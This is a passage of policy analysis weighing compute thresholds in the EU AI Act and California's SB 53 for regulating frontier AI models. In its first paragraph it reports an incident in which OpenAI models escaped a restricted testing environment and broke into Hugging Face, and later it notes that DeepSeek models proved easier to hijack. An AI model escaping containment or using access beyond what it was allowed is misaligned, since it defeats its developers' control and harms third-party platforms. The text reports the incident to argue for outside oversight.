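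An incident in July 2026 has also weakened his argument that rules for the largest companies would add little. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, describes how OpenAI models escaped a restricted testing environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The incident shows that a leading developer's own precautions can fail, so outside scrutiny of such companies is useful even if it covers nobody else. It doesn't show that a compute threshold would have prevented the escape, and the Act generally exempts testing before release.

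The first-filter defence works much better for models that a threshold catches unnecessarily than for those it misses. The provider of a harmless model above 10^25 FLOP has to do some paperwork and testing, and can contest the classification. But a dangerous model below the threshold may never reach the second-stage tests that would reveal the danger. Singer and Phillips-Robins cite DeepSeek's models, which fell below California's threshold even though US government testers had found them far easier to hijack than comparable American models.

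The EU can designate a capable model that falls below the threshold for the heavier tier, but this works only if officials look for such models and are willing to use the power. SB 53 relies on numerical definitions, so California would have to change the law to move such a model into the heavier tier.
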